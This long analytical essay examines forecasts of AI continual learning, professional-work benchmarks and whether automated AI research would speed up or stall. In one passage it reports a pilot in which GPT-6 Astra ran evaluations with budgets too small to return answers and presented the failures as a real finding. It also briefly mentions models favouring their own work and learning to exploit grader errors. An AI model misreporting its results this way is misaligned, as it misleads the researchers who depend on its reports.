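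Patel predicted in December 2025 that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and he expects gradual improvement, like that of in-context learning since GPT-3. He also expects diminishing returns once it works, because after the first thousand AI consultants had learned a great deal from their jobs, the millionth would rarely meet anything new. That seems right for what consulting jobs have in common, but an AI would still have to learn what is specific to a client from that client, however many copies work elsewhere.

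### Patel's dilemma

Patel used these observations to argue against short forecasts. A supply chain of firms sells AI companies RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that teaching these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do people's jobs is not imminent. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the billions of dollars that companies pay doctors and other experts for examples to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge directly into code. Millidge takes the size of the effort as a sign that the models still lack the core of learning.

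One reply is that the companies only need enough of this training to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then solve learning from experience. Patel initially found this very implausible, though he later changed his mind. He argued that people had been looking for an algorithm that learns from experience for most of a century, and the automated researcher would have to find it without a child's ability to learn. He added that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so he took the companies' purchases of such training as a sign that they expected models to keep generalising poorly.

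The dilemma is incomplete because a company can sell consultants a model that makes slides now and use the revenue to pay for research, even if it expects a better learning algorithm to make that model's training worthless in three years. The trade in training environments therefore suggests that the companies don't expect human-like learning in their next few products, but it is weak evidence of what they expect over the next decade.

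Patel also argues that firms have been slow to adopt AI because it lacks human abilities, not only because all new technology spreads slowly. He cites the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that an AI with human abilities would too. This is a good argument that habit doesn't explain the whole delay. But employers already know how to hire and supervise people and hold them responsible, and most have no such routine for an AI, so some of the delay may still be organisational.

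### How errors add up over a month

Even an AI with all the necessary knowledge has to avoid ruining the job along the way. In the simplest model, it has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If *h* is its 50% time horizon and *t* is the length of the job in hours, then:

*chance of success = 2^(−t/h)*

With the 27-hour horizon that METR found for the best public models, the chance of a fatal mistake is about 2.5% per hour. At that rate, the chance of finishing a month of full-time work (about 160 hours) without a fatal mistake is 2^(−160/27), or about 1.6%.

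METR's horizon already takes account of the mistakes that models correct for themselves. Now suppose that a better agent also notices and repairs some share of the mistakes that currently ruin the job:

| Length of job | No further repairs | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 40 hours | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 160 hours | 1.6% | 13% | 66% |

On average, the agent makes about four mistakes in a 160-hour job that would each ruin it if not repaired. Repairing half of them helps only a little, but repairing nine out of ten means that a job that would almost always fail usually succeeds. This is why Greenblatt's systems could complete months' worth of programming that they could check themselves. In MirrorCode, a related test, models spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch. The best score is 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

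An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A crash would have exposed the error. In work where the only feedback is that a client doesn't come back, even an excellent agent would repair few of its mistakes.

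The assumption of a constant error rate can fail for other reasons. New employees make many mistakes in their first weeks and fewer later, so they are more likely to succeed at a long job than their first week suggests. An AI that doesn't learn won't improve this way, and it may do worse as months of notes accumulate after its instructions. On the other hand, a single mistake rarely ruins a professional job. A client who finds a weak paragraph in a report will usually ask for a revision rather than cancel the contract.

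### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the broadest test of whether AI can complete paid projects. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects in 23 categories, such as game development, architecture, product design and video production. The projects had taken human professionals an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5 hours. An agent receives the brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

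Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but found that work, especially in design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so the evaluators don't score against one. They also thought automated evaluation was infeasible, because judging the files takes skilled computer use and some learning on the job. This is direct evidence for premise 3. The human judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, so professional quality was fairly clear to people even though it was hard to write down for a machine.

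In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard, mostly cheap ones that made up only 1.2% of the total value. Nearly half of the agents' work was of poor quality, and more than a third was incomplete. For example, one video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and one house changed appearance from one 3D view to the next. Many failures occurred because the agents couldn't check and fix their work, particularly when checking meant looking or listening.

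Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large gain for work that supposedly resists training. Two points in time are weak evidence for a forecast, but if the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the score would reach 90% in the second half of 2027.

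The error model gives a rough idea of how much harder these projects are than METR's tasks. It predicts that an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a project of average length about 48% of the time, and would do better over the whole set because most of the projects are much shorter than average. So Fable 5.2 does worse on freelance work than the model predicts, though not drastically worse.

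The index leaves out most of what defines long professional work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with the client (such as tutoring), a team (such as project management), or a wait before evaluators can judge the result (such as improving a website's search ranking). They also asked the freelancers to clarify unclear briefs, so the agents got cleaner instructions than many real clients give. Half of the projects would take a person less than a day and a half. A score of 100% would show that AI can do short, well-specified professional work, but would leave its ability to handle late results and unwritten context almost untested.

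### The work of a small research office

Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work, which restores some of the missing context. Its researcher Anson Ho began in February 2026 with three tasks from his job, and all three attempts failed (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). Claude Code built an interactive website for an economic model, but its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again, even after about forty comments. The worst attempt was at moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which Ho considered boring grunt work. One agent struggled to copy and paste, and another made up the footnotes.

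Ho gave AI a 50% chance of building the website by late 2027, of publishing an article by mid-2028 and of writing one by about the start of 2029. He doesn't expect to lose his job then, because once AI can do one part of a job, another part becomes the hard one. If AI learns to write better podcast questions, for instance, the scarce skill becomes asking a good follow-up question during the recording.

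The organisation then extended this into a larger study. In the method Mantell and Stewart describe, six models each attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, one attempt, and no human help. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

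Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% is still a failure. All of the work would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it, and the points may have come from the easier criteria. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. When asked for a chart in the house style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart.

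*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to find its own mistakes.

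The average score probably understates progress a little. Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks as AI masters them will always show AI failing at the tasks that remain. Real jobs also shed tasks that AI masters, as Ho's podcast example shows, so a person can remain necessary for a long time while AI takes over a growing share of the work.

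The study complicates the argument about recursive self-improvement. Several of its tasks are research tasks, and the models failed at much the same things as the agents in the CRUX experiments. So in both research and other professions, AI is good at the scored and well-specified parts of the work but poor at the parts that need judgment. AI companies have an advantage to the extent that more of their own work is scored and well specified.

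### Tests built to be graded

AI does much better on benchmarks designed for quick, regular grading, such as GDPval, a set of tasks from many occupations that OpenAI created with hundreds of experts. Ho reports that GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after GDPval came out, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. He attributes this gap to the benchmark's need for clean, self-contained tasks, which makes it a poor guide to messy work.

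A newer test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including finance, law, chip design and recursive self-improvement. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. Hong's study puts the same model well behind Fable 5.2. A model's rank on one professional test therefore seems to be a weak guide to its rank on another, perhaps because companies train their models for different kinds of work.

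Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they want to track the fields where the best models will matter most, and many tasks can't justify the price of those models. Companies that pay for training data are likely to make a similar choice. Some professions may therefore stay unautomated for years because nobody has tried very hard to automate them, which would look the same in employment statistics as a technical obstacle.

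### Training for one job after another

A company doesn't need a general solution to learning if it can keep finding valuable skills that its models lack, buying or building environments that teach those skills, and adding the environments to the next training run. If the models also carry over some of what they learn from one occupation to another, each new occupation should need less training than the last. Eventually they might learn a new job from a few examples.

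Money is probably not the main obstacle for skills that a whole occupation shares. A thousand environments for each of a thousand occupations would cost $10 billion at $10,000 each, while Patel estimates that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Paying people to grade the attempts could also be affordable. Judgments in the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average. Nesov's $3 billion of computing could cover about nine million long tasks with 16 attempts each. At that rate, grading all those attempts would take about 27 million hours, or a year's work for some 14,000 people, and would cost about $1.4 billion at $50 an hour. But this only works if a grader can see within minutes whether the result is good, which rules out work like a hiring decision that can't be judged for two years.

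Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that reinforcement learning could resemble the way people learn on the job. His best guess is that people mostly notice when something went well or badly, either from a colleague or from the outcome, and then change their behaviour a little. An AI could do the same. Compared with people, current AIs are worse at judging their own work in a way that stays reliable under optimisation, and they learn less from each update. Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking.

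He also thinks that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), with a bit of reinforcement learning, would probably solve Patel's transcript problem, but that companies haven't made it easy to use. He says other problems, such as confusion or poor planning, hold AI back in many tasks. He expects AI companies to make up for inefficient learning with large amounts of computing, many training environments, and skills that a model learns once and every copy can use. He therefore guesses that AI research will be fully automated before AIs match the best people at learning on the job. His view combines premise 3 with its apparent opposite, since he thinks professional work can be trained for but AI research will still be automated first.

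Writing under the same essay, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, describes how continual learning might arrive in small steps. A company could fine-tune its model every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the model's actual work. This method would be clumsy, but daily updates might be enough for many offices. The biologist could correct twenty dots on Monday and have a better assistant on Tuesday. The method would help less with work where mistakes can't be identified the same day.

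Computer use, the weakest area in Ho's trials, is also improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% and takes roughly 75 minutes.

### Resistance or delay?

Scores on professional work would stay low while scores elsewhere rose if the work resisted training, but would follow the same path later if progress were only delayed. Computer use is a good example of delay. In February, Ho cited METR's finding that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures but were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so computer use was about three years behind.

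Freelance projects also look like a case of delay. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that companies can train AI for a job only if the job has a simple recipe. For work with a clear brief and a result that a person can judge in minutes, premise 3 is true for a few years at most.

The evidence is much thinner for jobs that depend on months of accumulated context or on results that come late. None of these tests has an AI work in one job for a month, with a client who changes their mind and colleagues who remember what happened last time. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, but notes that this standard excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. The board-game results are the closest to a direct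 test of learning from experience, and the models had hardly improved on them by July. That is some evidence of real resistance to training, though it comes from a single game.

The forecast that AI research comes first would still hold if AI learned to do long professional work only later than the routine parts of AI research. A lag of two or three years would leave time for a great deal of progress inside the AI companies, though a few months would not.

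## Would automated AI research produce professional competence?

Suppose AI companies automate their own research two or three years before AI can do most long professional work. According to premise 5, the improved systems would acquire professional skills soon afterwards, so automating research at a few companies would soon affect every office. If premise 5 is wrong, those companies could have AI systems that are extraordinary at mathematics and programming but still can't do other professional work, such as editing a podcast.

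### Why Patel expects the gains to spread

Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, like GPT-3, because there is so much it can't do. But it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. If automated researchers make that much progress in a single year, he expects professional skills to improve along with other skills. His main examples of such broad progress are the transformer and reasoning models, which both proved useful far beyond their original tasks.

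Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that limitations such as data inefficiency will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated. He expects AIs to then learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

Patel's examples show that a general learning method may not produce a general model. A transformer can generate images only after training on images, so each new use of the method needed its own data. Better methods also account for only part of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Over those six years, companies also bought far more computing power, paid people to rate answers and write tasks, and learned from their customers. A year of automated research would have to replace all that or manage without it. So premise 5 requires either a way to produce professional training data quickly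 or a learner that needs hardly any.

### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data centre full of automated researchers could provide neither. His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and the same goes for AI.
2. AI companies don't have the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist at all.
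4. Simulation can't fix it either. Automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some of the data comes into being only when real people respond to a real product or decision.
5. The data will therefore come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves and thinks superintelligence is possible, but he denies that automated research would quickly lead to it.

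The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A school judged by its exam results, for instance, may teach little except the exam. Reed fears that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would seem to be approaching superintelligence while its gains failed to carry over outside the laboratory.

Suppose a model's score is its real quality plus the grader's error, and the two are independent and vary by equal amounts. If someone picks the top scorer from a thousand candidates, on average only about half of its lead is real, and the rest is lucky error. Training can make this worse, because the model may learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

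### Does professional skill need its own practice?

Reed thinks that AIs become good at what they get to practise and that this explains why their abilities are so uneven. He cites Mechanize, which sells RL environments and says that one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed asks whether the companies expect to go on solving week-long problems "all the way into the singularity".

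Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how much training in one setting helps in another. They trained small models in one of five simulated settings, such as an online shop or a household, and tested them in all five. Scores rose by an average of about 46 points in the setting where a model had trained and by about 3 points in the others. One model's shopping score fell from 29 to 10 after it trained on moving around a simple grid world. But within a single setting, training on easy tasks greatly improved scores on hard ones, by 60 points in the shop.

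Skills carried over better in an experiment on language tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 open-ended conversation prompts, using a reward model (a second network trained on people's preferences) to score the responses.

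| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Checked mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics practice helped with programming, and even with conversation, but the gains in conversation levelled off early. More checkable material didn't help. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions from several fields, scored only 30.3 on the same conversation test. The higher score needed a reward based on human judgment. (A language model graded the conversations, so the test is itself a proxy for what people want.)

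The best result for premise 5 comes from *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, a paper from Surge AI, which sells RL environments and so has a commercial interest in the result. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated the support desk of an online computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 records and 23 software tools, and trained a large model on 1,000 tasks in the simulation. Its success rate on new tasks at the same desk rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks, but all three involve using software tools and one is customer service for a shop, so the skills didn't have to transfer very far. The training also relied on tasks and marking criteria written by experts.

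Reed therefore seems right that being very good at one kind of work doesn't make a model good at a very different kind. These experiments are evidence against the view that professional skill will come as a by-product of excellence at AI research. They are weaker evidence against Patel and Kokotajlo, who expect automated researchers to invent better ways of learning. None of the experiments tested that, because each used an existing training method throughout.

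### Is the data really missing?

Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most jobs today are like programming without the internet. Plenty of text describes these jobs or gives advice about them, but little records the steps of doing them. Programming is the obvious exception, because code on the internet is the work itself.

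Reed's example is Dominion, a popular card game with a lot of strategy advice online. Claude writes convincingly about Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because it learned to produce advice that looks good rather than to win. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

Reed's Dominion example shows that reading isn't enough, but a model could also practice. Dominion has fixed rules and a winner, so a company that cared could have a model play it a million times. Reed's other examples, such as closing a round of start-up funding or negotiating with the Houthis, are harder to practice, and he writes that there is "no Github" for them.

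Some of the data exists even there. Investors and founders keep their emails, draft contracts and recorded calls, but AI companies can't access them. Reed partly concedes this when he says that organisations with data on real economic activity have far more power than they realise. AI companies can buy such data from its owners, or customers may share it in return for a better product. Reed is right that AI companies don't have the data, but his claim that it usually doesn't exist is too strong for much office work.

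### Could a fast learner practise on the job?

An AI that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing if there are no relevant examples. Reed adds that better algorithms have a weak record anyway, since most efficiency gains seem to come from better data. Patel and Han found much the same in their pretraining experiment.

But a new employee also starts without data about the job, and uses general skills to learn it from colleagues, customers and mistakes. An AI with human-like sample efficiency could do the same, so a laboratory that built one wouldn't need data from the profession in advance. This is the most promising route to premise 5, and Kokotajlo's forecast depends on something like it.

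Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that automated researchers could develop such a learner, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell whether one learning algorithm was better than another. He says evolution had such a set, which an isolated data centre lacks.

The comparison with evolution only partly helps him. Our ancestors never audited a company or edited a video, yet people can learn to do both. So the problems that shape a general learner have to be varied, but they don't have to include the jobs it will eventually do. AI companies have varied problems too, including unfamiliar games, obscure programming languages and old scientific datasets. They can measure learning directly on kinds of task that a model has never trained on:

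*learning gain = average score on the tenth attempt − average score on the first attempt*

An algorithm that raises this number across many unrelated kinds of task is probably a better learner in general. Patel's test with an unfamiliar video game is one such task. Tests like this would still miss part of professional work, because games and datasets don't contain a client who is unhappy but too polite to say so, whereas human ancestors dealt with other people all the time. A laboratory could more plausibly develop an AI that quickly learns tools and rules than one that quickly learns to understand clients.

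If it succeeds anyway, ten thousand copies each working in a different firm for a month would collect more than 800 years of experience, which the company could combine. If feedback arrives within days, the AIs might become competent within a few months of starting work. But they would not yet have seen the results of decisions that take two years to play out. So Reed could be right that AI has to practise in the real economy but wrong that this must be slow, at least for jobs with quick feedback.

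### Can a laboratory simulate the job?

AI companies already simulate a lot of office work. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind and three universities, suggests that models may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training on their own simulated and real interactions.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model of the same name, shows how far the simulated part can go. The model's developers survey common professional tasks and collect real files. A team of AI agents then builds local imitations of the software a professional would use, including its error messages. This process has produced thousands of environments with checkable tasks. Experts might also soon spend less time on the environments that do need them, since invertedpassion lists interviewing the expert among the steps AI agents could speed up. Building an environment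 may therefore soon take less than Reed's figure of a week of an engineer's time.

A simulated spreadsheet can behave almost exactly like a real one, but it is much harder to know whether a report written with it would have satisfied the person who requested the report. Reed's argument against simulation relies on two difficulties of this kind.

One difficulty is scoring. Reed asks how a future Claude could tell whether its new algorithm had made the next Claude better at becoming president if all it had was a benchmark for becoming president. He supports the point with a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatically graded solutions. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. That figure is adjusted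 for the inconsistency of the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted.

The share of acceptable solutions also rose from the older models to the newer ones, so the study doesn't support Reed's conclusion that test scores can go up without more of the code being good enough to use. That share may have risen about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR calls the evidence for this weak. Each model had only one attempt, with no feedback from the maintainers, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The automatic tests were clearly too generous, but their scores still rose as more of the code became acceptable, and a measure like that can guide progress for some time before Goodhart's law makes it useless.

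Reed also raises a difficulty about markets, which he calls more speculative. He borrows it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner has. Millions of people reveal what they want by what they do, and until they act, that information doesn't exist anywhere. If so, even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't produce it.

Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a strategy board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning before each game, and the other players make his plans worthless within about five minutes. He expects much the same to happen to an AI that leaves the data centre after a year of improving its algorithms.

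The market argument applies well to launching a product or running an election campaign. It applies much less to preparing a tax return or checking the design of a bridge, where the right answer doesn't depend on what buyers want. Human experts don't know in advance what buyers will want either. No publisher knows which novel will sell, so an AI only has to guess as well as the best publisher to match them. Publishers learn to guess well by seeing many books succeed or fail, but an AI company could buy sales records. The market argument therefore limits how far an isolated AI could surpass people in such work, but it is a weaker reason to think that AI couldn't match them.

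### How narrow capabilities can accelerate alone

Cunningham and colleagues' model makes Reed's forecast easier to state precisely. It defines *algorithmic efficiency* as the inverse of the computing needed to train an AI to a given level, so halving the computing doubles the efficiency. Higher efficiency improves both narrow and broad capabilities, but only the narrow ones improve the algorithms in turn, so this feedback loop can speed up regardless of what happens to the broad ones.

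How much broad capabilities gain depends on what economists call an elasticity, here the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Over a longer period:

*growth in broad capabilities = (growth in algorithmic efficiency)^elasticity*

Broad capabilities can be measured by the economic value they produce. The following figures are invented, but they show what happens if algorithmic progress doubles in pace every year and the elasticity either stays at 0.6 or halves each year:

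| Year | Algorithmic efficiency | Broad capabilities, elasticity constant | Broad capabilities, elasticity halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 6 times | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 12 times | 4.4 times | 1.5 times |

The algorithms improve equally fast whether the elasticity is constant or falling. If it is constant, economic usefulness accelerates with them, much as Patel expects. If it is falling, usefulness grows more slowly each year, even as the laboratory's own measures rise rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues call the rate at which the elasticity changes a "superelasticity" and include it as an extra term in their condition for acceleration in broad capabilities.

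They suggest that the elasticity might fall because ordinary scaling might make AI better than people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work, which lacks data. They find this plausible, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They also warn that dividing capabilities cleanly into narrow and broad is a strong simplification. Faster progress in narrow capabilities would probably include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, and it might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

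A later version of their model adds a second route to broad capabilities. More capable AI raises output and revenue, which bring in more data and computing, and these make AI more capable again. This is roughly the process Reed expects, although in the model it runs alongside the research loop. It can operate within a single company, whose customers supply money and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower than the one inside the laboratory.

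### Rapid progress without general superintelligence

Nathan Lambert's *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Reed's by a different argument. Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large groups of processors. He thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least for the current kind of model. Programs can measure training speed and the cost of an answer exactly, so agents can keep improving both. He expects much cheaper models, but not models that are "dramatically different in nature". He thinks AI could spread widely through the economy even without valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

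In his Interconnects essay on lossy self-improvement, Lambert argues that agents will do well at improving a single metric, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and track many metrics at once. Most of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% without making the model worse elsewhere. Lambert also worries that faster optimisation won't produce new paradigms such as continual learning.

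Continual learning is close to what the fast-learner route to premise 5 requires. Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could properly test a method for it, and Lambert doubts that automated optimisation would lead to one. If either is right, professional competence would be delayed even while AI research accelerated. Some experimental evidence supports Lambert's doubt. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval fell far short of a recent human invention, though they had much less computing power than a laboratory could use.

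Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, agrees with several researchers that current techniques solve problems people know how to state but don't magically generalise to fields where only part of the work can be checked. He treats mathematics as an exception. He says that foundational breakthroughs that take imagination would change his mind, and that the laboratories may already have some unpublished ones.

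Lambert's argument is mainly against superintelligence, and an AI can be a competent bookkeeper without being a superhuman one. He also says that the RL environments companies buy are often of poor quality, and that this is clearly fixable. Better environments could make AI competent in one occupation after another without any new paradigm.

Professional competence might then arrive without premise 5. One of the researchers Lambert discusses, Charlie O'Neill, expects AI to handle a month of ordinary office work within about two years, but expects a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity to take five to ten. (GPT-6 Astra summarised these forecasts for Lambert from a podcast.)

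### What would count for each side

The clearest test would use occupations for which nobody has built RL environments. Before its next training run, a company could choose forty such occupations and buy environments for a random twenty. After training, paying customers could rate the model's work in all forty. If scores rose by 30 points in the occupations with environments and by 25 in the others, that would be strong evidence that gains spread as Patel expects. Rises of 30 and 2, which is close to the ratio that Xi and colleagues found, would favour Reed's view.

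A single result like this would describe only current methods. It matters more whether the ratio changes as AI takes over more of the research. Patel's forecast implies that each new model should gain more in the neglected occupations, because its way of learning has improved. If the ratio stays flat while training gets several times more efficient, the elasticity in the Cunningham model is probably low or falling.

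Public results can't yet show whether automated AI research would produce professional competence. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, but outsiders don't know which kinds of project in the index the companies had trained their models to do. To find out, they would need a company to publish a list of the training environments it used. Even then, the twenty occupations without environments would be a fair test only if they were quite unlike the rest, because practice with spreadsheets helps in many occupations.

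Other signs would be easier to see from outside. Patel and Kokotajlo's view would gain strong support if automated researchers developed a learning algorithm on games and mathematics, and a model using it learned one employer's habits within weeks. Lambert's view would gain support if training and running models became many times cheaper while the kinds of work they could do hardly changed. Reed's would gain support if benchmark scores kept climbing while customers rejected as much of the work as before, or if the AI with the most customers in a profession consistently beat rivals that had better algorithms. Reed also suggests that AI companies may take over whole lines of business one at a time. If they open their own law firms and factories mainly to get the data, they probably don't expect their automated researchers to manage without it.

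## Does the feedback loop speed up or die out?

AI systems could take over most of AI research without progress accelerating. Premise 4 requires each improvement to speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. A company whose models write most of its code has a feedback loop, but the loop may be too weak to keep progress going without more staff and computing power every year.

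### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues build their condition for self-sustaining acceleration from elasticities (the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%), starting from a 1995 economic model of invention. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same training result needs half as much computing. With a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, we can write the speed of discovery as

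*dA/dt = k × A^E*

where *k* is a constant and *E* is the elasticity of new discoveries to existing efficiency. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

*growth rate = k × A^(E − 1)*

If *E* is below 1, growth slows as *A* rises. If *E* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and if *E* is above 1, it speeds up without extra staff or chips (self-sustaining acceleration). In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *E* has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

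AI adds another route from old discoveries to new ones. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI, and the more capable AI makes discoveries faster. To find the strength of this route, we multiply the elasticities along it, then add the result to the direct effect:

*E = (effect of existing algorithms on discovery) + (effect of AI capability on discovery) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability)*

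Take two invented cases. In the weak loop, *E* = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. In the strong loop, *E* = 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.2. They differ only in how much a more capable AI helps with research. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, later doublings take this long:

| Doubling | No help from AI (*E* = 0.4) | Weak loop (*E* = 0.8) | Strong loop (*E* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
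| 5th | 63 months | 21 months | 7 months |
| 10th | 42 years | 42 months | 3.4 months |

The weak loop shortens the tenth doubling from 42 years to three and a half, but progress still slows down. In the strong loop, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than eight years. This can't happen, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point. A strong loop might therefore run for a while and then weaken.

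Companies also hire people and buy chips every year, which makes a weak loop hard to tell from a strong one. If these inputs grow at a steady rate and *E* stays below 1, progress in the model settles at a pace proportional to 1/(1 − *E*). Raising *E* from 0.4 to 0.7 halves 1 − *E*, so the pace doubles and then stays at the new level. AI could therefore double a company's rate of progress while the loop was still well short of self-sustaining.

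### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the real loop speeds up or dies out. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort (researchers and computing for experiments) have both been tripling every year. If so, efficiency has doubled each time research effort doubled. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency has to make the AIs good enough to double research effort.

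Doubling efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, so the feedback loop sustains itself if each point brings about 15% more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8, in 2026, scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

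The factor of four is probably too high. METR (2026) cites another survey with a reported gain of about two, which would give only 4% per point, and notes that both surveys include strong cautions about such figures. People's time is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research. Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this means researchers' output has more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree.

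But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may help researchers more than the early ones did. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and putting them into the same formula moves the threshold a long way:

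| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | about 18% |
| 3 times | about 15% |
| 3.5 times | about 14% |
| 10 times | about 7% |

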